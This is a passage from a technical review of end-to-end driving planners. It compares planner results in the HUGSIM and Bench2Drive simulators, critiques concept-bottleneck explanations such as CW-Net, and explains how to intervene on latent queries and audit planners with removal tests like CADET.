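The gains are largest where the decoded outputs describe the danger well. The textbook planner usually treats a standing car as an obstacle on its search grid, so it plans a path around it. It hit the standing car in 16% of the scenarios that had one, compared with 39% for UniAD's planner. It also accounts for the forecast positions of moving cars at every time step, which helps with oncoming traffic.

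When a car steered towards the test car, the forecasts did not predict the turn, and the textbook planner had no other information about it. The textbook planner also left the route more often at junctions, because UniAD's road mask often missed the branch the route took. UniAD's learned planner did no better when cars steered towards it, even though it could use UniAD's internal vectors.

The textbook planner's caution explains only some of its gain. It reached 2.2 metres per second after one second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's planner. But it gained only 4.0 points in the scenarios where it was much slower than UniAD's planner over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points where the two drove at nearly the same speed.

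HUGSIM's scoring may also explain part of it. The simulator ignores the direction of traffic, so a planner can pass a standing car through the oncoming lane without penalty. Look also tested the planners on nuPlan, which does penalise this, and gave them true object positions and a map. The HUGSIM winner scored 81.6, while a lattice on the mapped route scored 90.0. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so the experiment offers little evidence about pedestrians.

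### The 182 crashes

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 runs. Of those 182 scenarios, the best textbook planner completed the route in 31, also hit a car in 131, and hit no car but did not finish in the other 20.

Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner rather than its perception. The decoded outputs, together with the car's own motion and the command, held enough information in those scenarios to avoid a crash and finish the route. In one of Look's examples, a car stood 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner drove on and hit it after four seconds, while the textbook planner treated the detected car as an obstacle and passed it on the left.

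However, the two planners did not receive identical outputs throughout a run, because the cameras showed different views once the cars' paths diverged. A slower car could also avoid a collision by arriving later, but in the textbook planner's largest losses, the faster car driven by UniAD's planner had already passed when the other car arrived.

The 131 shared crashes are harder to interpret. The boxes or forecasts may have been wrong, the textbook planner may have used good ones badly, or the collision may have been unavoidable. Running the same planner on the simulator's true boxes would have helped separate these cases, but Look leaves this to future work. He also tested only one perception network, and a network with a stronger learned planner might have gained nothing from the swap.

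### Latent vectors and true scenes

UniAD computes its boxes and forecasts from its internal vectors, so those vectors contain at least as much information. A learned planner that received them could in principle behave exactly like the textbook planner, so Look's result does not show that latent vectors are useless for planning. UniAD's planner had the information it needed in the 31 scenarios but did not use it well.

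Other networks make better use of their internal features. *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a video network to predict its own image features a few seconds ahead, and then to predict those features and the car's path together. It has no decoded boxes. *DriveWLA* (2026) plans from the internal features of a video model and a vision-language model. Both ran on the same 436 HUGSIM scenarios, which the simulator sorts into four levels of difficulty.

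| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's planner | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |
| Hybrid A* with optimisation | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| DriveWLA | 73.9 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 42.3 |

WA-JEPA scored three points higher than the best textbook planner overall but four points lower on the hard scenarios. The table cannot show how much of WA-JEPA's lead comes from planning with latent vectors, because these networks differ from UniAD in perception and training data as well as in their planners.

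*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) separates the effect of the planner from the effect of its input by swapping inputs between two learned planners in the CARLA simulator. PLUTO is designed to plan from true object positions and maps, while VAD normally plans from its own latent queries. The researchers trained each planner with each kind of input and measured the driving score on the Bench2Drive routes.

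| Planner | True scene | VAD's latent queries |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO's planner | 64.74 | 61.37 |
| VAD's planner | 48.76 | 44.31 |

Replacing latent queries with the true scene added three to four points, and replacing VAD's planner with PLUTO's added 16 or 17. The second gain fits Look's finding that a better planner can drive much better with the same perception, but it does not fill the gap in his study, because neither planner received VAD's decoded boxes. True labels also did not guarantee good driving, since the best camera-based network in the comparison scored 86.77, well above every planner that received the true scene.

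The format of the labels also greatly affects a planner's score. Another planner in *Bench2Drive-Plan* scored 37.80 with whole lanes and 58.78 with lanes cropped to the area around the car, because a fixed number of points describes a short stretch of road more precisely. A planner that receives only labels may therefore score poorly because of their format rather than because they lack information.

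In one change to VAD that bears directly on the display, the researchers let the planner use only latent queries that the network had classified as a road user or map element with at least 50% confidence. This raised the score from 51.42 to 56.38 in their best version. The planner still received each of these queries in full, including any unlabelled information it held, but no longer received queries for objects the network had not detected.

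Five planners also received a front-camera image along with the true scene, to test whether the cameras add anything. In CARLA, four of the five drove slightly worse with the image. On NAVSIM, which uses real photographs, three improved, by 0.85 to 6.88 points. Incomplete labels would produce this pattern, since a real street contains more unlabelled detail than a simulated one. The evidence is weak, however, because two planners got worse on NAVSIM, and the largest gain went to the lowest-scoring planner, which may have handled its labels badly.

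### A bottleneck made of sentences

Boxes and road masks describe geometry. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, published in 2024, uses descriptions in words instead. Its 643 concepts are short scene descriptions such as "a pedestrian crossing", some generated by the language model GPT-3.5 and others adapted from the nuScenes scene notes. A pretrained network turns each camera image x and each sentence s into a vector, and the concept score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

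score(x, s) = g_image(x) · g_text(s) / (‖g_image(x)‖ ‖g_text(s)‖)

A second network takes the scores from a sequence of images and predicts the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead. It predicts what a human driver did rather than planning a path.

On highway recordings, the concept model's average distance error was 0.97 metres. The same second network had errors of 3.79 to 7.95 metres when it used three kinds of ordinary image features. An earlier specialised model had reached 0.28 metres. For steering, the concept model was worse than all of them, with an error of 0.7 compared with 0.03 to 0.08.

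Besides the concept scores, the second network receives the car's past speed, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead. The distance a moment ago is an excellent guide to the distance now, so the network could predict the current distance well while making little use of the concepts. The researchers did not report a test without this history, and they left interventions on the concepts to future work.

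The concept scores may also leak information. The image vector in this kind of network has 512 numbers, and each score is one measurement of its direction. If the sentence vectors point in enough different directions, 643 scores determine the direction of the image vector completely, so the bottleneck could let nearly everything through. A random selection of 100 concepts can pass on much less, but its distance error was lower (0.22 metres, against 0.97 for all 643). The researchers suggest that many of the concepts were near-duplicates or too fine to recognise in small images. With 48 random concepts, the error on nuScenes was two centimetres, and with 300 it was four metres. Because the errors vary this much, it is hard to draw conclusions from any single figure.

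### CW-Net in a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to a planner made by the company Motional and tested it in a real car. The planner receives a list of road users, a map and a route from a separate perception system. One part generates candidate paths τ_1 to τ_k. Another combines each path with the scene h into a vector E(h, τ_i), and a final layer uses that vector to compute a reward for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

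The researchers replaced the final layer with a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′, and left the rest of the network frozen:

r′_i = R′(C(E(h, τ_i)))

The concepts, ten at most, are types of driving scenario such as "Approaching stopped vehicle", "Close to another vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". The classifier was trained on scenario labels, while the reward layer was trained to favor the same paths as the original planner. In nuPlan simulations, the new planner, CW-Net, performed within 1% of the original on every measure. But its concept classifier had an average precision of 23% and recall of 77%, so most of its positive predictions were wrong.

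The rewards depend only on the concept scores, which is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful, but the scores can't contain only the named concepts. Whether a cyclist is nearby, for example, is the same for every candidate path. If the scores held only facts like this, every path would get the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. Some scenario types might reasonably differ between paths, since one path may approach a stopped vehicle while another does not. Even so, if a network often gets the concepts wrong and still picks nearly the same paths, its scores probably contain other information about the paths. Joint training on unrounded scores makes this leakage easy.

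Two parts of the system also bypass the concepts. The path generator works directly from the scene, so the concepts affect only which candidate path is chosen. A set of hand-written safety rules can overrule the planner.

The team tested the car on a closed course and a private lot with a safety driver, and describes three episodes.

- The car kept stopping before a passenger pick-up area, and the driver blamed the area. The display showed "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, that score fell and the car set off. In this episode, the classifier ran alongside the planner instead of inside it, so the score could not have caused the stop.
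- The car braked beside a traffic cone while "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car braked at the same place again.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist while "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit him. The safety rules had stopped the car.

The cone test rules out the cone as the cause of the braking, but it does not show that the stopped-vehicle concept was the cause, because nobody set that score to zero and reran the planner. The cyclist episode is a real case of the passenger's mistake, since anyone who saw the car stop would have thought the planner had noticed the cyclist. The low concept score was a correct warning, and the driver responded by engaging the system at lower speeds.

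In an online study of 120 people, those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guesses than those who saw generic explanations (average ratings of 3.37 versus 5.46). A misleading explanation could also have changed what people believed about the car, so the ratings are not evidence that the concepts controlled the driving.

### Later work on concepts in driving

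Several later projects look for concepts in video or in an already trained network, without requiring a planner to work from them. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) explains predictions of what a human driver will do next. It criticises earlier concept bottlenecks for failing to model time, and pools features across video frames to produce its explanations.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained end-to-end driving network and links them to its prediction scores. The researchers found that learned correlations without a sound causal basis often affected the predictions. They also compared the network's predictions before and after manipulating it.

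*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study a planner with a single front camera. These small networks rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. The features recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although nobody had labelled them, and changing a feature could change the plan. All the tests were open-loop. The effects of editing objects in the camera images agreed only moderately with the effects of changing the features directly, and some features that responded to image content had no clear effect on braking.

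## How to intervene on a latent query

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a car braked because of where its network placed a pedestrian. If the planner takes latent queries as input, moving the pedestrian's predicted box won't affect the plan, because the box is only an output computed from the query. The tester has to change the query itself, which might be a list of 256 numbers, none of them labelled "distance". She can intervene on the whole list without understanding it, or work out which change to the list would move the pedestrian's predicted position.

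### Four kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What a change in the plan shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the query | The query's presence or something in it affects the plan | Whether the pedestrian's position matters |
| Add noise to the query | The planner is sensitive to some of the query's contents | Whether those contents have anything to do with the box |
| Swap in a query from another scene | The planner uses something that differs between the two queries | Which difference matters |
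| Edit the query until its decoder reports a chosen value | The planner responds to a change that moves the box as intended | Whether the edit also changed something that the box does not show |

Removal is the easiest intervention to run. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a removal test on SparseDrive that computes the perception once, takes out one road user's query at a time and reruns only the planning head. But removing a pedestrian's query is not quite the same as removing the pedestrian from the scene. Setting all the query's numbers to zero gives the planner a vector that real scenes may never produce, and which it may not interpret as the absence of a road user. Deleting the query from the list instead redistributes its attention weight among the remaining queries. Suppose the planner gave weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a pedestrian,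 a parked van and a cyclist. Deleting the pedestrian's query raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, so the plan may change partly because the van's weight has doubled.

There is also evidence from language models that replacing information is more dependable than removing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited the internal vectors of BERT, a language model, to change whether they represented a sentence's subject as singular or plural. They checked the edits with probes, small models that predict a property from a vector. At every layer, methods that replaced "singular" with "plural" were more reliable than methods that tried to erase the distinction. The erasure methods targeted only one property of a vector, so the result applies only loosely to deleting a whole query.

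Adding random noise to the query is a poor test of whether the box matters to the plan. With a linear decoder head, at most ten of the query's 256 directions affect the box, and on average only about 4% of the noise's squared length would fall in them, so a large change in the plan could come from the other 96%. Noise is more useful as a baseline, since an edit aimed at the pedestrian's position ought to affect the plan more than random noise of the same size.

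A swapped-in query has the advantage that the network produced it, but it may still clash with the rest of the input, for instance if it comes from a night scene and the input shows daylight. The best source is a nearly identical scene. In a simulator, the tester can render the same street twice, with the pedestrian 20 metres away and then 10, and put the second query into the first scene. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares more elaborate edits against the effect of swapping a whole vector, because a swap requires no training and transfers only what the network computed.

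With recorded drives, a suitable donor scene rarely exists. The tester then has to construct the query that she wants.

### Editing a vector in three steps

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for intervening on any trained network, including one with no concept layer. Its intended use is in medicine, where a doctor who disagrees with a network's finding in an X-ray could correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes. For an input x, let z = g(x) be the internal vector at some layer and f the rest of the network, so that the normal output is f(z).

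1. Train a probe q to predict the labelled concepts c from z, using a small set of labelled examples and leaving the network as it is.
2. Choose new concept values c′ and find the vector z′ nearest to z that the probe reads as c′.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get the new output, f(z′).

In its strict form, step 2 minimises the distance d(z, z′) subject to q(z′) = c′. Laguna and colleagues use a softer version that an ordinary optimiser can handle:

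minimise over z′: λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L_C penalises disagreement between the probe's output and the chosen values, and d is usually the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The positive number λ sets the weight of agreement relative to staying close to the original vector. In one example, a network misclassified a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter, and correcting several concepts in this way changed the prediction to grizzly bear. In another, setting concepts to false values changed a correct prediction of grizzly bear to polar bear.

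To measure how well a network responds to corrections, Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as

average of [ L_Y(f(z), y) − L_Y(f(z′), y) ]

where y is the correct final output and L_Y is the loss on it. The average covers many examples and many choices of c′, typically the true values of a random subset of concepts. Intervenability is positive if the corrections reduce the error. For a planner, y could be the path that the human driver took.

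A value near zero is hard to interpret because, as Laguna and colleagues point out, supplying correct values makes little difference to a network that already represents the concepts almost perfectly. If a driving network places a pedestrian within a few centimetres, substituting the true position will hardly change the plan, even if the planner depends entirely on that position. Testing such a planner requires a false value, such as 10 metres for a pedestrian who is 20 metres away. The recorded human path is then no longer the right answer, so the tester has to judge the new plan by whether it changed in the expected direction.

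### Results before and after fine-tuning

Laguna and colleagues first applied the three steps to ordinary networks trained without concepts. On animal photographs with 85 labelled attributes, correcting the attributes improved the networks' answers. On an artificial dataset whose 30 concepts fully determined the label, corrections also helped, though much less than in a concept bottleneck model.

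Corrections did not help ordinary networks on chest X-rays from two hospitals. The task was to tell whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 attributes taken from radiologists' reports, such as fractures. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have relied strongly on these attributes. Another possible explanation is that the probe was too inaccurate. Given one image with an attribute and one without it, the probe ranked the pair correctly only about 74% of the time in one of the two X-ray datasets, compared with 99% for the animals. The researchers warn that edits are likely to be spurious when a probe cannot predict the concepts accurately, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that the networks did not use the attributes.

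They then fine-tuned the networks to respond better. They left the encoder g and the probe fixed and retrained only the later part of the network on edited vectors:

minimise over f: average of L_Y(f(z′), y)

During this training, each example had a random half of its concepts set to their true values. This resembles Espinosa Zarlenga's full-intervention loss, but each correction goes through a probe instead of overwriting the concept's own score.

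After fine-tuning, corrections improved the answers on both X-ray datasets, and the fine-tuned networks outperformed concept bottleneck models. They were slightly better even without corrections. On the dataset from the Boston hospital, the fine-tuned network ranked an X-ray with a finding above an X-ray with no finding 80.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the original network and 76.5% for the bottleneck model. On a version of the artificial data in which 90 other relevant concepts had no labels, the original network was more accurate than the bottleneck model, and fine-tuning improved its response to corrections while preserving that lead. On the bird photographs, however, the fine-tuned network was visibly less accurate than the original before any correction.

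The improvement on X-rays does not show what the original networks relied on. Each edit writes correct concept values into the vector, and the retrained layers can learn to use them wherever the edit puts them. Fine-tuning a planner this way would make it respond to edited positions, but an engineer could not use the new planner to explain why the old one braked.

### The detection head as the probe

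A driving network's own detection head can serve as the probe. An optimiser can calculate how each number in the query affects the decoded box. For c′, the tester supplies a box 10 metres closer with the same size, heading and velocity. She then runs step 2 on the pedestrian's query and reruns the planner. The box on the screen moves with the edit, so the result applies directly to what the passenger sees. If the planner also receives the pedestrian's anchor box, as SparseDrive's does, she has to move that too.

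Detection heads are usually nonlinear, whereas Laguna and colleagues mostly used linear probes. When they tried nonlinear probes on the animal and artificial datasets, corrections became more effective. But a flexible head is also easier to exploit. The optimiser searches for the smallest change that produces the desired box, and that change might rely on a quirk of the head without affecting how the planner responds to the pedestrian.

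Canby and colleagues guard against this with validation probes, which they train separately on data not used to make the edits. They use these probes to check whether an edit fully installs the new value, which they call completeness (unrelated to the completeness of a concept list), and whether it leaves other properties unchanged. They found a trade-off between the two, and no method they tried was reliable at every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports the same checks on a newer language model. Its own method installed the new value perfectly, but a rival method disturbed other properties less in one set of tests.

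For a driving network, a second detection head trained on queries from other scenes could serve as a validation probe. With labels, the tester could add probes for the pedestrian's speed or a vehicle's brake lights. She cannot check unlabelled properties, and a leaky query may contain many of them. If vehicles close ahead often have their brake lights on, an edit that moves a vehicle closer may also change the query to indicate that its brake lights are on, and the planner may be responding to the lights.

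Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, edited driving networks in a simpler way. These networks receive lists of road users instead of camera images. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes to predict, from a vehicle's vector of 128 numbers, which square it would occupy one to four seconds later. They then changed the vector to

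z′ = z + α · (average of the probes' weights for the chosen square)

where α sets the strength of the edit. Another probe decoded the car's own plan, which changed in about six cases out of ten. This formula is quick to apply, but it does not search for the nearest suitable vector or stop when the vehicle reaches the chosen square, so the result depends on α.

### A query with two numbers

Much can depend on the choice of edit. Suppose a pedestrian's query is (10, 10), and the decoder head adds the two entries and correctly outputs a distance of 20 metres. The tester wants it to output 10 metres. The nearest vector that decodes to 10 metres is (5, 5), about 7.1 units from the original query. The vectors (0, 10) and (10, 0) also decode to 10 metres, but each is 10 units away.

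Three different planners could read this query. The sum planner sets the car's speed to half the sum of the entries. The difference planner sets it to 10 plus the first entry minus the second. The first-entry planner sets it to the first entry. All three set a speed of 10 metres per second before the edit, so watching the car in this scene would not show which planner it uses.

| Query | Decoded distance | Sum planner | Difference planner | First-entry planner |
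|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10), original | 20 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| (5, 5), nearest edit | 10 m | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
| (0, 10) | 10 m | 5 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| (10, 0) | 10 m | 5 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |

The sum planner depends on the same quantity as the decoder head, so it slows to 5 metres per second whichever edit the tester makes. The difference planner does not react to the nearest edit, even though the decoder is perfect. It reacts to the other two edits because they also change the difference between the entries, which the box does not show. A tester who used only (0, 10) would see the car stop and might wrongly conclude that this planner brakes for nearby pedestrians.

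The first-entry planner drives at 5, 0 or 10 metres per second, although the screen shows the pedestrian at 10 metres each time. To tell which speed is right, the tester needs to know what query the network would produce for a real pedestrian at that distance. If that query is (0, 10), the car would stop, and the nearest edit underestimates the planner's response. The tester can find out by swapping in a query from a simulated scene with a pedestrian at 10 metres.

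Which edit is nearest also depends on how the tester measures distance. Euclidean distance treats a one-unit change in either entry as equally large. If the first entry normally varies only a third as much as the second, the tester could reasonably weight its squared changes nine times as heavily. The nearest edit is then (9, 1), and the first-entry planner slows only to 9 metres per second. Laguna and colleagues saw a similar effect in real networks. When they measured closeness by the angle between vectors rather than by Euclidean distance, correcting the animal attributes slightly worsened the ordinary network's score instead of improving it.

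A query edited with the soft objective can also fall short of the target. In the two-number example, minimising λ(z₁′ + z₂′ − 10)² + ‖z′ − z‖² lowers each entry by 10λ/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.8, each entry falls by about 3.1, so the head's output is 13.8 metres and the sum planner slows only to 6.9 metres per second. The tester would detect the shortfall by decoding the edited query before looking at the plan.

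### Swapping part of a query

Researchers who study language models often swap only part of a vector, hoping to transfer a single concept. The difference planner shows how this can mislead. Suppose a pedestrian at 10 metres produces the query (5, 5). Swapping in the whole query leaves the speed at 10 metres per second, which correctly shows that the planner ignores the distance. Swapping only the first entry gives (5, 10) and slows the car to 5 metres per second, while swapping only the second gives (10, 5) and speeds it up to 15.

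Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this trap in general form. A misleading direction v can arise as the combination of two others:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected direction carries the information but has no effect on the output, while the dormant direction can affect the output but normally does not vary with the information. For the difference planner, the disconnected direction is (1, 1)/√2, along which both entries rise with the pedestrian's distance. The dormant direction is (1, −1)/√2, along which one entry rises as the other falls. Their normalized sum is (1, 0), which is the first entry alone, so swapping that entry appears to transfer the pedestrian's distance to the planner even though the planner never uses that distance.

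Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when the changes are small, the effect of swapping a whole vector is the sum of the effects of swapping its perpendicular parts. In the example, the changes of −5 and +5 metres per second add up to zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector moves the output in the opposite direction. They found that in a small language model judging a film review, swapping along one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole vector. That direction had been trained to have a large effect. In their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the network's own response.

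A tester who searches for the direction that changes the plan most should therefore expect to find one with a large effect, whether or not the planner normally uses it. Laguna and colleagues' edits avoid this particular bias because their probe and distance measure do not take the final output into account.

### Vectors that the network never produces

An edited query may be unlike anything the planner received in training. When Laguna and colleagues plotted original and edited vectors for the artificial data, the edited ones mostly stayed among the originals at λ = 0.2, but many lay outside them at λ = 0.4. Their main experiments used λ = 0.8. Higher values of λ made corrections more effective, so the most effective settings may also produce the vectors least like the originals.

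Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three widely used editing methods shift a network's internal representations away from those it naturally produces. They also built a tiny network to show that an edit can appear to succeed while changing the answer by a route the network never normally uses. The network has three hidden units and separates class A from class B, with two natural examples of each. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both B examples as A, but for one of them, the new answer comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for all four natural examples.

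A planner could likewise slow down because an unnatural vector activates units unrelated to pedestrians, and the tester would see the response she had hoped for. An unnatural vector can also be harmless if it differs from real ones only in directions that the planner ignores. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell the two cases apart. They advise researchers to report how far edited vectors depart from natural ones and to repeat each edit in different contexts, because an edit that looks harmless in one context may change the output in another. The tester could compare the distance between an edited query and the nearest real one with the usual distance between real queries.

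### Copies in other queries

Latent queries exchange information through attention, so a pedestrian's position may also be present in the query for a nearby cyclist. Suppose a planner reads the pedestrian's distance in metres from both queries and sets the car's speed, in metres per second, to half the smaller value. Both distances are 20 metres, so the car drives at 10 metres per second. If a tester changes the distance in the pedestrian's query to 10 metres, the car slows to 5 metres per second. But if she changes it to 40 metres or deletes the query, the car does not speed up, because the distance in the cyclist's query is still 20 metres.

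Testing only by removal would suggest that this planner ignores the pedestrian. It is more informative to edit in both directions, and to edit at an earlier layer, before the queries exchange information, and rerun everything after it. Even then, the BEV features may contain another copy of the information. Makelov and colleagues also mention that in language models, normally inactive parts of the network can take over when an edit disables the usual ones. An unchanged plan is therefore weaker evidence than a changed one.

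### Predictions and control edits

A changed plan is not enough by itself either, because almost any large edit might change the plan somehow. In one example from Jeon and colleagues, assigning a vehicle to a randomly chosen square made the car's own plan zigzag. The tester should therefore write down in advance what each edit ought to do. Moving a pedestrian closer along the car's path should slow the car, and moving the pedestrian well away from the path should let it speed up. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies a similar standard to driving models that write out their reasoning before they act, testing whether changing the meaning of that text leads to a corresponding change in the path.

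A series of small edits is more convincing than a single large one. If the decoded distance goes from 20 metres to 18, 16 and 14, the speed should fall steadily, whereas a sudden jump could mean that the edit has activated something unusual. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* varied the strength of individual internal features in this way and tracked the planned path's curvature and braking at each setting.

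The tester also needs control edits, which should leave the plan unchanged. In the two-number example, the edit from (10, 10) to (15, 5) is exactly as large as the nearest edit, but the decoded distance stays at 20 metres. The sum planner keeps its speed of 10 metres per second. The difference planner speeds up to 20 and the first-entry planner to 15, so both depend on something the box does not show. The control therefore distinguishes the sum planner from the first-entry planner, which the nearest edit did not, since both slowed to 5 metres per second. With a real query, the planner could react to such a control because the edit changed useful unlabelled information, such as a raised hand, or merely because the edited vector is unusual.

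Another control applies the same kind of edit to a road user who should not affect the plan, such as a pedestrian walking away behind the car. If moving this pedestrian slows the car as much as moving the one in front, the test gives no evidence that the planner was braking for the pedestrian ahead. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) uses a comparable test for edits to a driving network's input, comparing how far a pedestrian shifts the plan with how far a large edit shifts it when the correct plan should stay the same.

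## What interventions on driving planners have shown

SparseDrive's planner receives a feature vector and an anchor box for each detected road user, so researchers can remove road users from its input one at a time. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CADET*, using the published network on 81 moments from nuScenes. The planning head reads the 50 most confident detections, and the researchers tested every one with a confidence above 0.25, or 4,016 detections in all. For each one, they set the feature vector to zero and reran only the planning head, with the planner's memory of earlier moments cleared.

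The influence of road user i is the distance between the plans with and without its query:

r_i = ‖f(Q, e) − f_∖i(Q, e)‖

Q is the full set of queries, e is the ego status, and f_∖i is the planner with query i zeroed. The researchers report the relative change in the plan, so 0.05 means that the plan changed by about 5%.

| Road users removed | Average influence |
|---|---|
| Able to affect the car | 0.046 |
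| Irrelevant | 0.005 |
| Most influential irrelevant one in each frame | 0.048 |

Road users that could affect the car changed SparseDrive's plan about 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones did. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model depends mostly on relevant road users, but that in some frames it depends as heavily on an irrelevant one as on a relevant one.

The second conclusion rests on comparing a maximum with an average. In a related measurement on the same frames, the researchers counted 64 relevant road users and more than 3,000 irrelevant ones, or nearly 40 irrelevant ones per frame. The largest of 40 values will usually be well above their average, even if the differences between them are mostly noise. It would have been fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant road user with the most influential relevant one in the same frame.

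### How CADET decides who is relevant

A formula that the researchers call a physics prior sorts the road users:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

Here c is the network's confidence in the detection, and π is how much the road user, or its predicted movement, overlaps the car's path. The urgency τ rises from 0 to 1 as the time to a collision gets shorter, and is 0 for anything stationary, off the path or moving away. The weight ω depends on the class and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. A road user counts as relevant if ρ is at least 0.6 and as irrelevant if ρ is below 0.2.

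CADET looks for shortcuts by combining the prior with influence:

score = Ĩ · (1 − ρ) · (1 + λσ)

Ĩ is the influence divided by the largest influence in the frame. σ, which is weighted by λ, measures how much the influence varies between environments such as rain and night, but a test on single frames gives no value for it. The score is zero whenever ρ is at least 0.6, so that relevant road users are not flagged. CADET flags road users that score above 0.5, an average of 1.63 per frame.

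Because each influence is divided by the largest, some road user always gets an Ĩ of 1, even on a quiet road where removing it moves the plan by only a millimetre. If that road user is irrelevant, its score is at least 0.8 and CADET flags it, however small its effect. The 81 frames contained only 64 relevant road users, so some frames must have had none.

The prior also depends on the network's own detections. Suppose a car has stalled in the lane, and the network detects it with a confidence of 0.3 and places it half outside the planned path. With a class weight of 1, ρ is 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15, so the car counts as irrelevant. If the planner brakes for it anyway, CADET may report a shortcut. The same could happen with a police officer standing beside the lane with a raised palm, because the formula has no term for hand signals.

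### A stability test that a repair could not fail

CADET can also repair a plan by zeroing every flagged query and running the planning head again. Guo and colleagues judge the result with two main measures:

- Stability is 1 minus the average change in the plan when they alter irrelevant road users.
- Response is the share of cases in which altering a relevant road user, for example by making the vehicle ahead brake, moves the plan in the expected direction.

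A third measure checks that the plan stays the same when only the style of the scene changes, for instance from day to night.

The first stability test had a flaw, which the researchers describe in a later version of the paper. The test used the physics prior to choose which road users to alter. If a repair deletes every road user with a low prior, it has already removed everyone the test would alter, so the plan cannot change and stability is always 1. The later version adds tests that do not use the prior to decide which road users are irrelevant. One inserts extra objects into a scene and measures how far the plan moves.

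These replacement tests need scenes in which the researchers know what is irrelevant, so they work only on a synthetic benchmark. On nuScenes, the paper still reports the original test, as an upper limit on the benefit. There the repair raised stability from 0.887 to 0.896, but it also increased the average distance from the human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues argue that a real improvement in what the planner depends on barely changes its distance from the human path, but the results would look the same if the repair had achieved very little.

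The synthetic benchmark has 400 simple scenes and a hand-written planner. The planner brakes for real hazards, but the researchers also gave it two shortcuts that make it brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The table shows several repairs to this planner, with stability measured by the insertion test.

| Queries the repair deletes | Share deleted | Stability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
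| None | 0% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Random ones | 13% | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| The most influential | 38% | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| All with a low prior | 67% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Those that CADET flags | 13% | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Even deleting queries at random makes the planner more stable, because it has fewer objects to react to. Deleting every query would make it perfectly stable, but it would not brake for anyone. Deleting the most influential queries makes the planner as stable as CADET's repair does, but correct responses fall from 0.69 to 0.17 because many of the deleted objects were real hazards.

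Deleting every object with a low prior gives the best stability and keeps the correct responses, but it removes two thirds of all objects, and the planner had never relied on 72% of those removed. Stability and correct responses are therefore not enough to show whether a method identifies the actual shortcuts, so the researchers also compared each method's flags with the shortcuts they had planted. CADET was right about 95% of the objects it flagged and found 89% of the planted cases. Flagging by influence alone found 92% of the planted cases, but only 34% of its flags were right.

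The benchmark suits CADET because mailboxes and billboards stand beside the road, where the prior is usually low. A planner that braked too hard for every white van in its lane would also be relying on a shortcut, but the prior would keep CADET from flagging the van's query.

### What a deleted query leaves open

CADET shows that SparseDrive's planner uses the queries of nearby road users. Like any removal test, it does not show that the planner uses the position or class decoded from those queries. If deleting a vehicle's query makes the planner stop braking, the planner could have been using either the vehicle's distance or its brake lights.

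Guo and colleagues calculate relevance partly from decoded positions and velocities, so the 9.5-fold difference means the planner must be responding to something that varies with them. That could be the position itself, the size of the vehicle in the image, or a general signal of importance that earlier layers learned to encode in the query.

SparseDrive's planner receives an anchor box for each road user as well as a feature vector. The researchers describe zeroing the feature vector but do not mention the anchor box. If they left the anchors in place, the planner still had the position of every "removed" road user, and the test measured only the effect of removing the feature vector. A planner that relied entirely on anchor positions would then have seemed to ignore other road users.

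The same limitation applies to the noise test in *CausalVAD* (2026). Adding strong noise to the features that link VAD's planner to other road users raised the collision rate from 0.44% to 1.87%.

### Removing objects from PlanT 2.0

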